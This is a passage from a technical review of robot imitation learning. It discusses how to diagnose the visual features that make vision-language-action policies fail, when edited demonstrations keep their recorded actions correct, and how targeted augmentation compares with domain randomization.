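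Zhao and colleagues fine-tune the policy on its own shortest successful run in each difficult scene. Across three VLAs in simulation, they report that this improved robustness more than fine-tuning on data from random scenes or from a search only for high failure rates. Like RoboART's follow-up, the method uses actions that worked in the altered scene, so it doesn't have to assume that the old actions still work there. But people still chose which 25 numbers could vary, so Q-DEG in this form can't detect whether the policy depends on something else, such as the mug's material.

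### Letting a model propose the variations

Vision-language models have worked well for proposing variations in the wording of instructions. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, give GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a brief task description, and ask it for instructions that a robot might fail to follow. A simulated robot tries them, and the ones that fail go into the next prompt as examples. One policy was tested on two standard sets of simulated tasks. Its success rate fell from 90% with the original instructions to 53% with the generated ones on the first set, and from 79% to 3% on the second.

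The loop needs the robot's results because, as Karnik and colleagues point out, VLMs can't reliably predict which instructions will make a policy fail. This agrees with the poor predictions in the RoboMD comparison. The method also relies on the prompt to keep the instructions feasible. A policy may fail on a vague instruction because the instruction doesn't specify the task, which would not be a weakness of the policy. The same loop could propose visual changes, but it would need a reliable way to reject those that alter the task.

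*Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) uses a VLM to relabel existing demonstrations and pick out shorter sub-tasks within them, without a fixed list of labels. Writing prompts for image edits is a similar job, and some systems that replace backgrounds already use a language model for it.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) comes closer to proposing physical features. A VLM chooses the points where software deforms an object, and a search looks for small shape changes that cause failure. In grasping tasks, the VLM's choices led to severe failures in fewer steps than human choices did, but in drawer opening the human choices caused almost complete failure immediately. A new shape can require a new grasp, so these shape changes need checking before they go on a list of irrelevant features.

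*AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses a VLM instead of a person to mark what matters. The VLM produces saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, and training pushes the policy's attention toward those parts. This avoids the human annotation that CIVIL requires, but the maps, like CIVIL's boxes, mark whole objects rather than their properties.

### How reliably models judge a robot's results

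A fully automated search also has to decide whether each run succeeded. A simulator can check this from the positions of the objects, but for a real robot, researchers increasingly ask a VLM to judge the recording. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.50.

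The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Judges did well when an object's movement showed the outcome, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two small parts touch. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to call the attempt a success, and longer reasoning did not correct this. The five judges built to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Cropping the video to the decisive region raised the best judge's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 answers but making 160 correct answers wrong.

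These errors make a harmful feature look less harmful. Let a be the share of successes that a judge recognises and b the share of failures. If the policy's true success rate is p, the judge reports a rate of

pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

If a and b stay the same when the scene changes, a true drop of d appears as a drop of (a + b − 1)d. A balanced accuracy of 0.77 means that a + b = 1.54, so a 30-point drop appears as about 16 points. At a balanced accuracy of 0.60, it appears as 6 points. With enough runs, the features would still rank in the right order. But a change such as dim lighting could make the recordings harder to judge as well as the task harder to do, which could change a or b and therefore the order.

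FailBench doesn't test the task of RoboART's critic, which compares still images with a requested edit. If the critic mistakenly accepts an image with a blue mat in which the generator has also reshaped an object, the policy may fail because of the object, and the software will attribute the failure to the mat. The panel also didn't include the most capable models of 2026, so 0.77 is not an upper limit on what VLMs can do.

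### What is lost without the person

There is a good case for having a model list the features, since the people in DFA's pilot study did this poorly. A model can produce a long list for every new scene, and common sense about a task is a reasonable guide to which features to include. If a listed feature turns out to be harmless, testing it takes only a few extra runs of the policy. Missing a feature is more serious because no later step will look for it, but people miss features too.

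*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) offers some contrary evidence. A person watched a VLA fail and wrote a correction such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", which software turned into a brief adjustment of the robot's movement. Reusing these corrections on failed simulated runs recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones. GPT-5 mini watched the same failures and wrote the same kind of correction, but recovered none in up to ten attempts.

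But the researchers wrote the human corrections themselves and gave the model only a simple prompt. The task also required judging when and how far to move. Kwon and colleagues note that a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, handles the meaning of a task better than precise control. A model may therefore be good at suggesting that a table's texture is irrelevant even if it can't estimate how many centimetres the gripper missed by.

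However, the image and the request may not reveal the owner's preferences. Suppose two people have identical kitchens and both ask for "the mug", but one will take any mug and the other wants the glass one. A model that receives only the image and the request has the same information in both homes, so unless it answers at random, it gives the same answer about whether the material matters and is wrong in one of them. A more capable model would have the same problem. It could learn from the owner's earlier requests or ask, but the owner would still be supplying the answer.

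This mistake is also more harmful than an unnecessary item on a list, because it affects every edited copy. A VLM that judges the results using the same assumption will count the wrong mug as a success.

The robot doesn't need to ask its owner about every feature, which could be tiresome, since most owners may not care what their mugs are made of. A vision-language model can propose the features, runs of the policy can show which ones cause failures, and the robot can ask the owner only about those. If the mug robot works on a marble table but fails when the mug is glass, it only needs to ask whether a glass mug is acceptable. The owner's answers may still be wrong, as DFA's users approved some invariances that contradicted the instruction.

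## Which edits leave the demonstrated actions correct

Targeted augmentation depends on the old actions still being correct in the edited scenes. To state this exactly, let o be a recorded observation and a the action the person took. An editor g turns o into g(o, z), where z is the version of the edit, such as a marble or a steel table. The pair (g(o, z), a) is a valid training example only if

correct(g(o, z)) = correct(o) = a

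where correct(o) is the right action in o for the user's task. Chen, Kiami and colleagues (2023), in *GenAug*, state this condition for their system, which uses a text-to-image model to regenerate objects, clutter and backgrounds in robot images. Often several movements would do, and then a only has to be one of the correct actions in the edited scene.

A diagnosis shows only what the policy does, so it can't establish that the demonstrated actions stay correct after an edit. A user who calls a feature irrelevant is claiming that they do, for every observation in the demonstration and every value of the feature that the editor might insert. That requires the user to want the same result in all those scenes and the same movement to still produce it. Users are the best judges of what they want, but they can be wrong about whether the movement would physically work.

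### Edits that pass, fail or depend on the task

Changing the table from wood to marble leaves the demonstrated actions correct if the task is to fetch a mug. If the task is to slide a heavy pan across the table, the pan may travel further on marble, which would make the recorded push wrong. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of GenAug, which reuses the recorded action on the assumption that it still works, without accounting for material, friction or deformation.

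Changing the mug's colour leaves the demonstrated actions correct if the instruction is "bring the mug", but makes them incorrect if it is "bring the blue mug", even though the two edited images may be identical.

The glass mug is harder to classify. Peng and colleagues say that a robot could reuse its ceramic-mug actions on a glass mug if the user wants all mugs handled alike and the glass one is similar in size and shape. Even then, smooth glass may need a firmer grip. GenAug's prompts include glass, marble and wood, and the editor keeps the object's outline fixed. This is reasonable for that study's robot, which picks objects up from above with a suction cup, but riskier for a two-fingered gripper, especially if the recorded actions include grip force.

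A bowl that is irrelevant to the reach when it sits beside the mug becomes an obstacle when it sits between the gripper and the mug. DFA's test tasks treat a distractor in the way as relevant. GenAug deletes a generated distractor if its bounding box overlaps the target object or the place where the object should go. A bottle halfway along the arm's path would pass this check, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the recorded movement won't hit any added object.

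Raising the table makes the demonstrated action wrong, but software can calculate a new one. If the table and mug rise by 8 cm, the grasp must be 8 cm higher. A policy is equivariant to a change if its actions change in a matching way, π(g·s) = g·π(s), where s is the state of the scene and g is the change. Invariance is the special case in which the action stays the same.

*RoCoDA* (Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses equivariance to make new demonstrations in a simulator. The software moves an object to a new position and keeps the gripper's recorded path relative to that object. The robot's base hasn't moved, so the software adds a straight segment that brings the arm from its actual starting point to the shifted path. It then runs the movement and discards it if the robot fails, a test that an image editor doesn't perform.

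### What a wrong invariance does to the training data

Suppose a blue mug and a red mug stand on opposite sides of the gripper, each 10 cm away, and the owner wants the blue one. The blue mug is on the left in half of the demonstrations, where the correct movement is −10 cm, and on the right in the other half, where it is +10 cm. The owner mistakenly says that colour doesn't matter, so the software copies each demonstration with the two colours swapped and the action unchanged.

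| Image | Origin | Action in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Blue left, red right | Recorded | −10 cm |
| Blue right, red left | Edited copy | −10 cm |
| Blue right, red left | Recorded | +10 cm |
| Blue left, red right | Edited copy | +10 cm |

Each image now appears with two contradictory actions. A network that minimises squared error learns their average, which is 0, so the gripper comes down between the mugs. With three swapped copies of each demonstration, the average for "blue left" becomes (−10 + 3 × 10)/4 = +5 cm, towards the red mug. A diffusion policy can represent both actions instead of averaging them. If it reproduced the training data faithfully, it would reach for the red mug half the time with one swapped copy and three quarters of the time with three.

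Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove a general version of this result. If a model has to give the same output for every input in a set, its mean squared error on that set is at least the variance of the correct outputs. In the example the correct outputs are −10 and +10, so the variance is 100, and a larger network can't reduce the error below that. The theorem covers models with the invariance built in. Augmentation only pushes a policy towards invariance, so the recorded examples still have some influence on its outputs.

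Wang and colleagues also tested a related bound on success rate, using robot policies trained by behavioural cloning. One policy was built so that flipping the image left to right also flipped its action. This is correct for stacking a triangle on a cube but wrong for a sorting task in which the cube must go left and the triangle right. If a fraction c of the tasks is stacking, the policy's success rate should be at most 0.5 + 0.5c. Its success rate followed this limit closely as c varied, while an ordinary network's stayed roughly constant.

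The two-mug example produces contradictions because the demonstrations include both arrangements. If every recording showed a single blue mug, the copies would show a single red one, and no recording would contradict them. The robot would bring red mugs, and training error would not reveal the problem because the policy could fit all the data perfectly.

Wang and colleagues use the term "extrinsic" for a symmetry that turns familiar inputs into ones outside the data. An earlier paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), called an incorrect symmetry "necessarily detrimental to learning" but suggested that an extrinsic one may help. Wang and colleagues show that it can also hurt. Making a policy ignore one cue can leave it dependent on another that is harder to learn. In another version of the sorting task, the two sides of the workspace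 had different shades of grey, so mirrored scenes never occurred in the data. The mirror-symmetric policy had to use the shades to tell left from right, and it succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

These results measure performance on data like the model's training data. Augmentation is meant for scenes that were not recorded, such as the mug on marble, where an incorrect action matters even though no recording shows the correct one.

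### Partial and conditional invariances

Unlike DFA, the formal condition can allow blue and green mugs but not red ones. It has to hold only for z in an allowed set, here {blue, green}, and the software draws its edits from that set. Wang and colleagues similarly define correctness for one input and one transformation at a time. They cite image classification methods that choose augmentations separately for each class or image.

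Leaving red mugs out of the edited copies does not teach the robot to refuse them. The copies show the same action for blue and green mugs, and the robot may well extend it to red ones. To prevent that, the training set needs a scene with a red mug in which the person does something else, such as reaching past it for a green one. Editing a demonstration of fetching the only mug on the table can't produce that example.

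If the software applies a partial invariance to every case, it can hurt performance mainly in a few of them. Wang and colleagues trained a digit classifier that treats an image and its quarter turns and reflections as the same. This is fine for a printed 8, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9. The classifier's overall accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network, but its accuracy on 6s was 63.1%, compared with 94.9%. A robot's average success rate could hide a problem with red mugs in the same way.

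Whether an edit is valid can also depend on the rest of the scene. If the instruction is "bring the darker mug", the software can turn the other mug from white to yellow but not to black. A mug's material may not matter when the robot carries it to a table, but a metal mug shouldn't go in the microwave. In these cases the allowed edits differ for each observation, and the software must check the whole edited scene against the instruction.

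### Edits that require other inputs to change

Many policies receive more than a colour image, and the condition applies to all of their inputs together. Turning the blue mug red makes the recorded action wrong for "bring the blue mug", but changing the instruction to "bring the red mug" makes it correct again. The system in *Semantically Controllable Augmentations for Generalizable Robot Learning* (Chen, Mandi and colleagues, 2024) also changes the instruction when it replaces an object. If it replaces a box with a plate, "Put the apple in a box" becomes an instruction about a plate.

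A new object also needs a new depth image, which records the distance to each visible point. For small datasets, the same system redraws the depth image from a three-dimensional model of the new object. For large datasets, it edits only the colour images, and the policy trained on them does not use depth. Changing an object's material can also require a new depth image, because depth cameras often measure the surface behind glass or return no reading at all. If an editor turns a ceramic mug into glass and keeps the old depth image, the real robot may never receive that combination of inputs.

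Joint readings have to change whenever the arm's position does. If an editor raises the table and mug in the image by 8 cm but keeps the old readings, the arm appears to grasp the mug from 8 cm too low. RoCoDA avoids this mismatch by running the new movement in a simulator and recording the new states along with the new actions.

### When parts of a scene can change independently

In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) worked out when software can combine parts of different recordings without violating the physics. Any ball on a billiard table can hit any other, but at most moments each ball rolls on its own. At those moments, software can replace one ball's motion with its motion from another recording.

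CoDA describes a scene as a list of components, such as the positions of the arm and the objects. For each recorded step, a table called a mask lists which components of the next state depend on which parts of the current state and action. CoDA takes two recorded steps, finds a group of components that is independent of everything else in both, and copies that group from one step into the other. It then computes a mask for the combined step and rejects the step if the copied group is no longer independent, for example because two balls would now collide. With n recordings of m independent parts, this can give up to nᵐ combinations, or 1,000 for ten recordings of three parts.

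In a simulated game of Pong with 50,000 recorded steps, adding one CoDA step for each real one raised the mean success score from 22.8 to 66.6. With 250,000 recorded steps, the score rose less, from 78.2 to 85.0. These runs used a mask that a neural network had learned. For two simulated robot tasks, Pitis and colleagues instead wrote a rule by hand that treated objects as independent if they were more than 10 cm apart.

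CoDA produces physically possible steps, but imitation learning also needs the recorded actions to be correct. While the arm is still reaching for the mug, it doesn't affect the mug. Software could therefore move the mug to the other end of the table, and the scene would still be possible, but the arm would be reaching for an empty spot. This does little harm in reinforcement learning, because the software recalculates the reward and the movement gets none. In imitation learning, the robot copies the recorded action, so it would learn to miss the mug. Pitis and colleagues treat texture changes as a special case of CoDA in which the designer already knows that texture doesn't affect the physical state.

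Learning the mask is also difficult. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, found that CoDA's learned masks were unreliable in a simulated kitchen and produced impossible scenes. Their own method, CAIAC, estimates only how much the robot's action influences each object j:

Cⱼ(s) = I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s)

CAIAC scores each object by the mutual information between the action A and the object's next state S′ⱼ, given the current state s. The score is zero if knowing the action doesn't help predict what happens to the object. CAIAC swaps objects whose score falls below a threshold. It assumes that objects rarely affect one another and skips CoDA's final check, so a small share of its scenes may be impossible.

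The kitchen recordings contained only a few sequences of tasks, so the light, for example, was on only when the microwave was open. Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the policies with the other objects in random states. The robot opened the microwave in 75% of trials with CAIAC, 7% with CoDA and 1% without augmentation. It moved the kettle in 81%, 18% and 7% of trials, respectively. On the other four tasks no method exceeded 14%, possibly because the recordings didn't show how to begin those tasks from the arm's starting position, and recombining scenes can't add movements that weren't recorded.

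CoDA and CAIAC look for things that the action doesn't affect, whereas imitation requires things that shouldn't affect the action. RoCoDA is closer to this requirement. It divides the state into a relevant part s_C and an irrelevant part s_I, so that

π(s_C, s_I) = π(s_C)

Which parts of a scene are irrelevant changes during a task. When a robot stacks three blocks, the position of the third doesn't matter until the arm goes to fetch it, as long as that block isn't in the way while the arm places the second on the first. RoCoDA starts a new phase whenever the gripper opens or closes, and it swaps irrelevant parts only between recordings in the same phase.

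In simulated block stacking, a policy trained on the original demonstrations succeeded 0.3% of the time. Moving objects and transforming the actions to match raised this to 58.7%, and also swapping irrelevant parts, which leaves the actions unchanged, raised it to 69.3%. On an assembly task and a coffee task, swapping added only about two points, which is within the spread of the three training runs. Most of the improvement therefore came from the transformed actions.

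Ameperosa and colleagues also tested unfamiliar textures and distractors on a task with one object and a basket. Transformed actions alone gave 99% success there, so swapping could hardly improve on that. With unfamiliar textures, plain CoDA reached 6.3%, compared with 64.0% without augmentation. They do not explain this drop, so it is weak evidence about CoDA in general.

RoCoDA normally also varies colours. Ameperosa and colleagues turned this off for block stacking because the colours determine the order of the blocks. They knew this from the task and could not have learned it from the division into phases.

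## Varying one diagnosed feature or randomizing all of them

Suppose the owner of the mug robot has confirmed that the table's surface shouldn't matter, and the recorded movement still works on marble. The software can vary the surface alone, or it can also vary the light, clutter and wall colour in case the policy depends on those too. Varying more features protects the policy against more unexpected changes. But each added feature requires assuming that the demonstrated actions stay correct when it changes, and covering them all may take many more copies of the demonstrations.

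### Randomizing the whole scene

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on simulated images to locate objects on a real table. Simulated images differ from camera images in ways that usually cause a network to make errors. They varied the simulated images so much that a real image might look like one more variant, rather than trying to make them realistic.

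For every training image, their software redrew the textures of the objects, table, floor, backdrop and robot. The new textures were plain colours, gradients and checker patterns, which don't resemble a kitchen. The software also moved the objects, added up to ten distractors, changed the lights, and shifted the camera within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box.

On 480 webcam photographs of eight geometric shapes, the networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot then used two of the most accurate networks to pick up objects from clutter and succeeded in 38 of 40 trials. Ordinary planning software chose the robot's movements, so the trials tested perception rather than a visuomotor policy.

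Tobin and colleagues also removed one kind of variation at a time. When they left distractors out of training but still randomized textures, lights and camera positions, the error in real scenes with distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. The error for an object alone rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm. Randomizing many features therefore does not guarantee robustness to a feature that the designers left out.

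The designers also made choices about relevance. Every object got a random texture, so a network could learn to find a cube but not a *blue* cube. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses this choice in the quantity that training minimises:

L = E_e E_x E_{y|x,e} [ℓ(o(x, e), y)]

Here x stands for the relevant properties of the scene, e for the irrelevant ones, o(x, e) for the resulting image and y for the correct answer. The function ℓ measures the network's error, and E means an average. Training pushes the network to ignore e if y doesn't depend on e, which is also the condition a valid edit has to meet.

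If e is a list of features (e₁, …, eₘ), domain randomization randomizes all of them. Targeted augmentation randomizes only the diagnosed feature eⱼ and keeps the others as recorded. A simulator can also vary x, for instance by moving the mug, because it has the mug's new position and can supply a new y. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) makes a related distinction between domain randomization, which changes the scene before the simulator renders it, and data augmentation, which changes the rendered image.

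Randomization still requires some knowledge of the real scene. Practitioners use it when they don't know the target setting or can't easily train there, but according to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), they usually first build a simulator close to the real robot and calibrate it. The random variation then has to cover only the remaining differences.

Some later variants choose the variation more carefully. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes a method that repeatedly compares a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the real robot, then adjusts the distribution of simulated scenes to bring the two closer. This comparison brings randomization closer to diagnosis. Automatic Domain Randomization makes the simulated scenes progressively harder. RoboTwin 2.0, a recent generator of simulated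 data for two-armed robots, uses structured randomization.

Broad randomization helps on average, though not on every task. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on seven simulated tasks, making four copies of each of 15 demonstrations with different surfaces and lighting. Success with unseen textures rose by 10.0 percentage points on average. It rose by 48.3 points for putting two groceries in a basket but fell by 11.4 for putting a bowl in a drawer, though the drawer estimate is imprecise, with a 90% interval from −21.9 to −0.8 points. The copies replayed the recorded physical states and changed only their appearance, so incorrect actions in the copies can't explain the drop.

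### How many copies it takes

The simplest argument for varying one feature is that it requires far fewer versions of a demonstration than randomizing all of them. With VIMA's 29 shapes and 81 colours, one object can have 29 × 81 = 2,349 appearances, and two objects can have 2,349² = 5,517,801 combinations of appearances. If a user establishes that only the colour of one object is irrelevant, 81 versions of the demonstration, including the original, cover every possibility.

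This comparison exaggerates how much data randomization needs, because a network may not need to see every combination. If the software gives both objects a new colour in each version and cycles through the 29 shapes, 81 versions include every colour and every shape of both objects. If it picks colours at random, it takes about 400 versions on average before every colour of one object has appeared. That is five times as many as the targeted method needs, compared with 68,000 times as many for all 5.5 million combinations.

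Whether such a small sample is enough depends on how much the features interact. A policy might detect a white mug on wood and a blue mug on white marble but miss a white mug on white marble because its edges are hard to see. Copies that change only the mug or only the table would not include that case.

In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied whether policies can handle new combinations of familiar feature values. With N features and k values each, there are kᴺ combinations, but showing every value at least once takes only about kN changes to the scene. For ten mugs, ten tables and ten kinds of lighting, that is 1,000 combinations but only about 30 changes. One of their strategies, Stair, changes one feature at a time and keeps the earlier changes. In simulation, Stair and two similar strategies generally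 did better than drawing whole combinations at random.

On a real robot, a policy trained on data from such a strategy succeeded in 59 of 90 tests of new combinations. A policy trained on the same number of demonstrations without deliberate variation succeeded in 22. But the result depended heavily on earlier training data. When Gao and colleagues left out BridgeData V2, a large collection of other robot recordings, the policy trained on varied demonstrations succeeded in only 28 tests. In entirely new environments, the success rate was 77.5% with both the variation and the earlier data, 27.5% without the earlier data, and 2.5% without the variation.

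These numbers come from new demonstrations, so they don't directly show how many edited copies a policy would need. But they suggest that the counting argument is stronger for a policy with little prior training. DFA's policies for its two simpler environments learned from only ten demonstrations each, and such policies may need to see many more combinations than a model pretrained on other robots' data.

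### How far features interact

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether two unfamiliar features together do more harm than the worse of them does alone. They used a real robot that picked up cans, bottles and snacks. Its policy had learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations and succeeded 91.7% of the time in familiar scenes.

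| Change in the scene | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New distractors | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera angle | 45.8% |
| New table texture and background | 55.6% |
| New table texture and distractors | 50.0% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that adding distractors or a new background to a new table texture makes the task no harder. But the robot results are also compatible with new textures and new distractors each reducing success independently. The robot kept 58% of its original success rate with new table textures (52.8%, down from 91.7%) and 88% with new distractors. If those losses were independent, the combination would give 52.8% × 0.88, or about 46%, which is close to the observed 50%. With three textures and twelve trials for each, a single trial shifts the result by almost three points. The robot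 also never faced the two most harmful changes, table texture and camera angle, at the same time.

Their simulations are more informative because they cover all 21 pairs of seven features. For 16 pairs, success with both changes was within 6% of success with the more harmful change alone. Two of the other five pairs were easier than the more harmful change alone, so at most three were noticeably harder.

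Xie and colleagues also trained policies on 5 to 100 simulated scenes, each with a random value for every feature, while keeping the number of demonstrations the same. The largest loss of success from changing one feature shrank from 40 points to less than 10. The simulator had 81 training textures for the table, floor and objects, which allow 81³, or more than 530,000, combinations for these three surfaces alone. Training on 100 scenes removed most of the loss even though they covered a tiny share of these combinations. With the extra variety, success in the training scenes themselves fell slightly.

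So randomizing everything is far cheaper than the counting argument suggests, at least for these tasks. Diagnosis can still be useful, because a policy's weak points are hard to guess in advance. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced a simulated test with 10,030 tasks across seven kinds of change. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results on it for several VLAs trained on the unaltered tasks, including these four:

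| Policy | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| MemoryVLA | 10.3% | 50.2% | 65.3% | 89.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| LaST₀ | 80.2% | 36.3% | 86.5% | 88.8% |

A new camera position hurts the performance of UniVLA and MemoryVLA most, while LaST₀ is fairly robust to it and is affected most by a new starting pose. Varying the same features for all of these policies would therefore help some more than others.

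All four do best with new backgrounds and next best with new lighting, which are also among the easiest things to edit in an image. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) also does best with these two changes, succeeding 98.3% of the time under new lighting and 93.3% with new backgrounds, but 69.7% with a new camera and 66.0% with a new starting pose. An arm that starts somewhere else needs different movements at first, so edited copies of a demonstration that keep its original actions can't fix the weakness with new starting poses, whether they vary one feature or all of them.

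### Whether variation in one feature helps with another

If training on varied tables also made a policy less sensitive to lighting, an incomplete diagnosis would matter less. To look for this effect, Jiang and colleagues measured how much a policy network's internal features changed when only the scene's appearance changed, relative to how much they changed when the objects or the arm moved. Without augmentation, the ratio was 0.216 for surfaces and lighting and 0.213 for the target object's colour. Randomizing surfaces and lighting reduced the first ratio to 0.036, but the colour ratio only to 0.157. The colour ratio fell to 0.048 in policies that also trained on recoloured targets.

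The network therefore became much less sensitive mainly to what the software had varied, but it did not become more successful with unseen target colours. Compared with randomizing only surfaces and lighting, recolouring the target changed success by −2.0 or +0.5 points, depending on whether the robot's two cameras showed the same new colour. The policies may already have coped with those colours. Measuring changes in a network's internal features is therefore a poor substitute for running the policy, as DFA's search does, to see whether a feature causes failures. The measurements come from a single training run per task and condition.

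Behaviour sometimes improves more widely than the internal measurements suggest. Xie and colleagues found that randomly cropping the training images, which changes no texture, helped their real robot with new table textures as well as new camera angles. RoboART's three targeted conditions also improved performance under lighting and backgrounds for which the team had collected no new data. Neither result makes it possible to predict which other features will benefit, so tests after fine-tuning need to include features that the software did not vary.

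### DFA's fine-tuning comparison

Peng and colleagues compared targeted and random augmentation in all three of DFA's simulated environments. In the simplest, 2D Navigation, an agent moves to a coloured goal. In Minigrid, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and goes to the goal. Both have only four ordinary colours and no changes of shape, so they have far fewer combinations to cover than VIMA. 2D Navigation has 16 combinations when there is a goal and one distractor.

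In the adaptation phase, the software fine-tunes the policy on the user's demonstration and its edited copies. Peng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing what the copies vary:

- random augmentation, which draws on all the listed features without human feedback
- feedback from people who saw only the robot's failure
- feedback from people who also saw a counterfactual demonstration
- an oracle that always chose the correct feature

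The researchers tested each fine-tuned policy on ten new tasks that matched the user's wishes. More accurate feedback made fine-tuning more efficient, so the oracle was the most efficient, followed by feedback with counterfactuals, feedback without them, and random augmentation.

The two human conditions did not use each participant's answers directly. Peng and colleagues simulated them from the accuracy measured in the user study. If people in an environment named the right feature in a share q of cases, the software augmented that feature at the same rate and augmented at random otherwise. Assuming that each run used one or the other, the expected success rate is

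S(q) = q · S_correct + (1 − q) · S_random

When counterfactuals raise accuracy from q₁ to q₂, the expected gain in policy performance is (q₂ − q₁)(S_correct − S_random). For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 80% and the correct feature beat random augmentation by 30 points, the gain would be 12 points. One can calculate this without training policies for the two human conditions. The user study had already shown that counterfactuals improve accuracy, so better feedback had to produce better policies as long as the correct feature beat random augmentation. The new evidence from fine-tuning is the size of S_correct − S_random.

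The simulation may also understate the harm from human mistakes. Random augmentation can include the right feature by chance. If a user confidently but wrongly blames the table, the software would vary only the table, and the policy would stay just as dependent on the mug's material.

The comparison also covered only cases in which the changed feature was irrelevant, so it did not measure the harm from users wrongly approving an invariance. It did not compare targeted augmentation with a policy trained from the start on a broadly randomized simulator. It supports the narrower claim that, with one new demonstration and a correct diagnosis, varying the diagnosed feature makes better use of the copies than random editing does.

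### Concentrating effort on real robots

Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, studied a closely related choice on real robots. A team that can collect only a limited number of new demonstrations can spread them equally over the table, lighting, camera and distractors, or concentrate them on the features that matter most. Each new demonstration varied one feature, and a person recorded new actions for it, so invalid edits were not a problem.

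To decide, they trained policies with different numbers n of demonstrations for feature i and fitted a curve to the results:

Φᵢ(n) = 1 − a(n + m)ᵇ

The curve predicts overall success in scenes where several features may change. The number m counts the demonstrations that don't vary feature i, and a and b are fitted constants, with a positive and b negative, so gains shrink as data accumulate. If the current number is nᵢ, the expected gain per demonstration from K more is

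[Φᵢ(nᵢ + K) − Φᵢ(nᵢ)] / K

If adding 20 demonstrations under varied lighting is expected to raise success from 50% to 60%, and adding 20 with varied tables only to 52%, varying the lighting takes priority. In their main method, Zha and colleagues grouped features into pairs and used the whole demonstration budget on the pair with the largest expected gain.

With 100 extra demonstrations, this method averaged 66.9% success over five simulated tasks, compared with 55.4% for an equal split across features. The more obvious rule of putting all the demonstrations into the feature with the lowest success rate averaged 58.5%. The feature that lowers success the most is not always the one where more data helps most. That is a problem for any method that only diagnoses which features cause failures, although adding edited copies may improve success at a different rate than adding new demonstrations.

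Concentrating demonstrations on fewer features also worked better on real robots. A pretrained VLA learning to put a computer mouse in a drawer succeeded 58.3% of the time when 20 extra demonstrations were concentrated on table texture and lighting, and 31.3% of the time when they were spread over all the features in proportion to their expected gains. With 100 demonstrations, the success rates were 66.7% and 33.3%. Across the real tasks, the concentrated method beat the other strategies by up to 26 points. Each policy had only about 15 real trials, so a 25-point gap on a single task could easily be due to chance, but the agreement across tasks is more convincing.

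Concentrating demonstrations on a few features did worse when the features mattered about equally. In a simulated pick-and-place task with 20 extra demonstrations, spreading them over all the features gave 67.5%, while concentrating them on the best pair gave 62.0%. Concentrating them also did worse when the choice of feature was unreliable. When the method used a separate curve for each feature instead of each pair, it reached 51.1% on a simulated task of pulling a cube with a tool, while an equal split reached 62.7%. Zha and colleagues suggest that single-feature curves do poorly because each is based on a small range of data.

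Their diagnosis also required 12 trained policies to fit the curves for pairs in the simulated tasks with five visual features, and on hardware it requires roughly 10 to 20 trials for each policy and feature. Instead of running these trials, another version measures how similar a policy's embeddings are for training and test images, much as RoboART does. This version did about as well as the original in three simulated tasks and chose the same features in two of the real tasks.

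### When to use which

Suppose that a policy fails in a new kitchen and there is enough computing time for a fixed number of copies. Targeted augmentation would bring success to T if the diagnosis is right and leave it at W if the diagnosis is wrong. Broad randomization would bring it to R either way. If q is the probability of a correct diagnosis, the targeted method has the higher expected success when

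q > (R − W) / (T − W)

With W = 20%, R = 60% and T = 70%, the diagnosis has to be right more than 80% of the time for varying only the diagnosed feature to beat randomizing all of them. If randomization only reaches 35%, the two approaches break even when the diagnosis is right 30% of the time. The better randomization works, the more reliable a diagnosis has to be to justify relying on it alone.

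Randomization is better suited to a manufacturer that ships robots to thousands of unknown homes, because nobody can diagnose failures in kitchens the robot has not entered, and a simulator can produce varied scenes with little effort. An owner whose robot fails in one kitchen can already see the shift, so a diagnosis is possible.

The time needed to make each copy matters more when a generative model has to edit real recordings. A 30-second demonstration at ten images per second has 300 images, so 80 new versions require 24,000 edited images and 400 require 120,000. This difference may hardly matter in a simulator, but it could determine which approach to use when the image generator is slow.

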